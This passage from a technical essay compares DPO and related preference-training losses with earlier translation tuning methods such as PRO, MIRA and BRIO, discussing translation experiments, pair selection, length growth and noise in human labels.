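P(A, then B, then C) = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B) + exp(r_C)] × exp(r_B) / [exp(r_B) + exp(r_C)]

Rafailov and colleagues derive a version of DPO from the Plackett-Luce model of rankings. Each output's reward is β times the increase in its log probability since the start of training. Before training, all the rewards are zero, so any ranking of three candidates has probability 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/6. The first factor is the top-ranked candidate's share of the probability across all three. Edunov and colleagues' sequence likelihood loss is minus the log of such a share, calculated from model scores instead of rewards. They derived it by applying likelihood training to whole outputs,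 without a model of human choice.

Shared details would be better evidence of borrowing than shared formulas. Nobody would choose the same numbers as PRO's sampling settings by accident, but DPO contains no comparable details. BRIO's margin is a similarly specific choice, and SLiC uses it, with a citation.

### Preference losses return to translation

Within months of DPO's publication, Yang and colleagues used it on translation models. They wanted translations as good as those from minimum Bayes risk decoding without generating and comparing many candidates for every input. Instead, they generated and compared candidates once, for the training data, and trained the model on the resulting preferences.

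For each source sentence, the model samples 8 to 32 translations. Each translation's score is its average BLEURT similarity to all the samples. Suppose the similarities are 0.6 between A and B, 0.5 between A and C, and 0.3 between B and C. Leaving out each candidate's comparison with itself, A averages 0.55, B 0.45 and C 0.40, so they rank in that order. Pairs from this ranking go into the ordinary DPO loss. The method needs no human translations or annotators.

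The table gives Chinese–English results for a model with about seven billion weights.

| Model and search method | BLEURT | COMET | BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, beam search | 60.3 | 77.0 | 16.4 |
| Original, minimum Bayes risk with 32 samples | 63.4 | 78.3 | 14.3 |
| After DPO, beam search | 63.9 | 78.7 | 18.0 |

After training, plain beam search matched the slow method on the learned metrics. It also raised BLEU, which the slow method had lowered, so the gain probably doesn't come only from exploiting BLEURT. There were no human ratings to confirm this.

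The familiar problems also appeared. In a separate set of runs, lowering β to 0.1 raised BLEURT to 64.5 but cut COMET to 71.3 and BLEU to 9.9, and the outputs became repetitive. On French–English, a version of the model already trained on human translations fell from 44.2 to 27.3 BLEU after DPO because its translations became too long. Minimum Bayes risk decoding had not consistently helped that model either, so it may have gained little from training on the pairs.

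Yang and colleagues also compared ways of choosing pairs. The table gives BLEURT scores after training with different numbers of samples per sentence.

| Pairs used | 8 samples | 16 samples | 32 samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best with worst | 63.3 | 63.9 | 63.9 |
| Best with middle, and middle with worst | 63.9 | 64.2 | 63.6 |
| Each candidate with the next in the ranking | 62.5 | 62.4 | 60.4 |
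| As above, but skipping some candidates | 62.3 | 63.5 | 62.9 |

With 32 samples per sentence, training on the 31 pairs of neighbours in the ranking gives almost no improvement over the untrained model, while training on just the highest- and lowest-ranked samples gives one of the best results. Neighbours in a long ranking are nearly equal in quality, so many of those preferences are close to noise. PRO had excluded such pairs twelve years earlier by requiring a minimum difference in BLEU+1. Yang and colleagues don't cite PRO and seem to have found this independently. They do cite older statistical work on minimum Bayes risk, some of it by their co-author Bill Byrne, so they borrowed the ranking method from that era but not the tuning method.

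Contrastive preference optimization, which followed in 2024, is closer in form to the old losses. It drops DPO's reference model, applies a logistic loss directly to the difference between the two translations' total log probabilities, and adds likelihood training on the preferred translation. The logistic loss is the same as that of PRO's classifier, but the scores come from a neural network instead of a linear model. BRIO had already combined a ranking loss with likelihood training, though its ranking loss was a hinge loss.

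Newer translation methods such as *M^2PO* (2025) take several pairs from the candidate translations of each sentence. The results for neighbouring pairs suggest that the number of pairs matters less than how far apart the two candidates in each pair are.

### What dropped out along the way

BRIO, SLiC and DPO kept the idea of comparing candidates but dropped many of the techniques that had accompanied it, some of which might still be useful.

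MIRA chooses its hope and fear candidates using both the model's scores and the judge's ratings, whereas preference pairs are usually chosen using the judge's ratings alone. In the running example, the judge's best and worst outputs are A and C, which the total log probabilities already order correctly. With the task costs multiplied by 20 to bring them onto the scale of the scores, the hope candidate is A (−10 − 4 = −14) and the fear candidate is B (−6 + 10 = 4), a pair the model orders incorrectly. Tang and colleagues found that offline training needs outputs the model might write, which is a reason to try selecting pairs this way. Such selection wouldn't help with a fixed dataset of two answers per prompt, because each prompt has only one possible pair.

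Statistical systems also merged each round's candidates with those from earlier rounds, so that new weights could not bring back old mistakes. BRIO revived part of this procedure by generating new candidates for a second round of training, which raised the single-word ROUGE score from 47.8 to 48.0. It did not merge the two sets. Merging may matter less for a neural network, whose weights change in small steps, than for a line search, which can move weights any distance. Merging also kept PRO's monsters in the training data for later rounds.

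SLiC-HF is an obvious place to try PRO's cap on length differences. When Zhao and colleagues trained it directly on human comparisons of other models' summaries, the loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer without levelling off. Even the best checkpoint averaged 41 words, compared with 24 before training and 27 for human-written summaries. They suspect that the other models' outputs were too unlike their own model's. Training on the model's own samples did converge, but still at about 38 words, so the source of the pairs explains only part of the growth. A length cap would be easy to test, but balancing chat data by length has had mixed results, so the benefit may be modest.

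Corpus-level objectives are the hardest to bring back, because chat has no equivalent of corpus BLEU. But some goals for a chat model apply to its answers as a group. A developer might want answers to average 100 words, with some at 50 and others at 150. A loss that rates each answer separately can only push every answer towards 100, whereas a corpus-level loss could target the average and still let lengths vary. The same applies to how often a model refuses borderline requests.

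### Is the resemblance only formal?

One could still argue that the shared formulas mean little because everything around them has changed. The most obvious difference is scale. PRO's smallest system could have about 3,000 pairs per weight, whereas SLiC-HF's direct version had 64,000 human comparisons for 770 million weights, or about 12,000 weights per comparison. The IPO paper's objection to unlimited score gaps therefore matters much more for large networks.

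The way outputs are scored has changed even more. When SLiC-HF replaced SLiC's measure of similarity to a human-written summary with a model of human preferences, similarity as measured by single-word ROUGE fell slightly, from 35.1 to 34.7. But similarity was no longer a good measure of success, since raters who saw four summaries of each of 100 posts chose the SLiC-HF summary 73% of the time and the human-written one 13% of the time.

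Human judgements are also far noisier than a metric, which always gives the same output the same score. When Rafailov and colleagues had people compare DPO's summaries with PPO's, two raters agreed only 65% of the time. SLiC-HF's ranking model matched the recorded human choice on 73% of held-out pairs. A loss that treats every label as certain is reasonable for BLEU+1 but much less so for human preferences.

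Yang and colleagues' experiments are the best evidence against the purely formal view. They used a preference loss on translation and scored outputs with an automatic metric instead of human labels, yet still got overlong outputs and a BLEURT score that rose while other metrics fell. Chat data and human raters therefore can't be the sole cause of these problems. Scale might still be the sole cause, since a network with seven billion weights is very different from a linear model, but PRO's monsters came from a system with only a handful of features.
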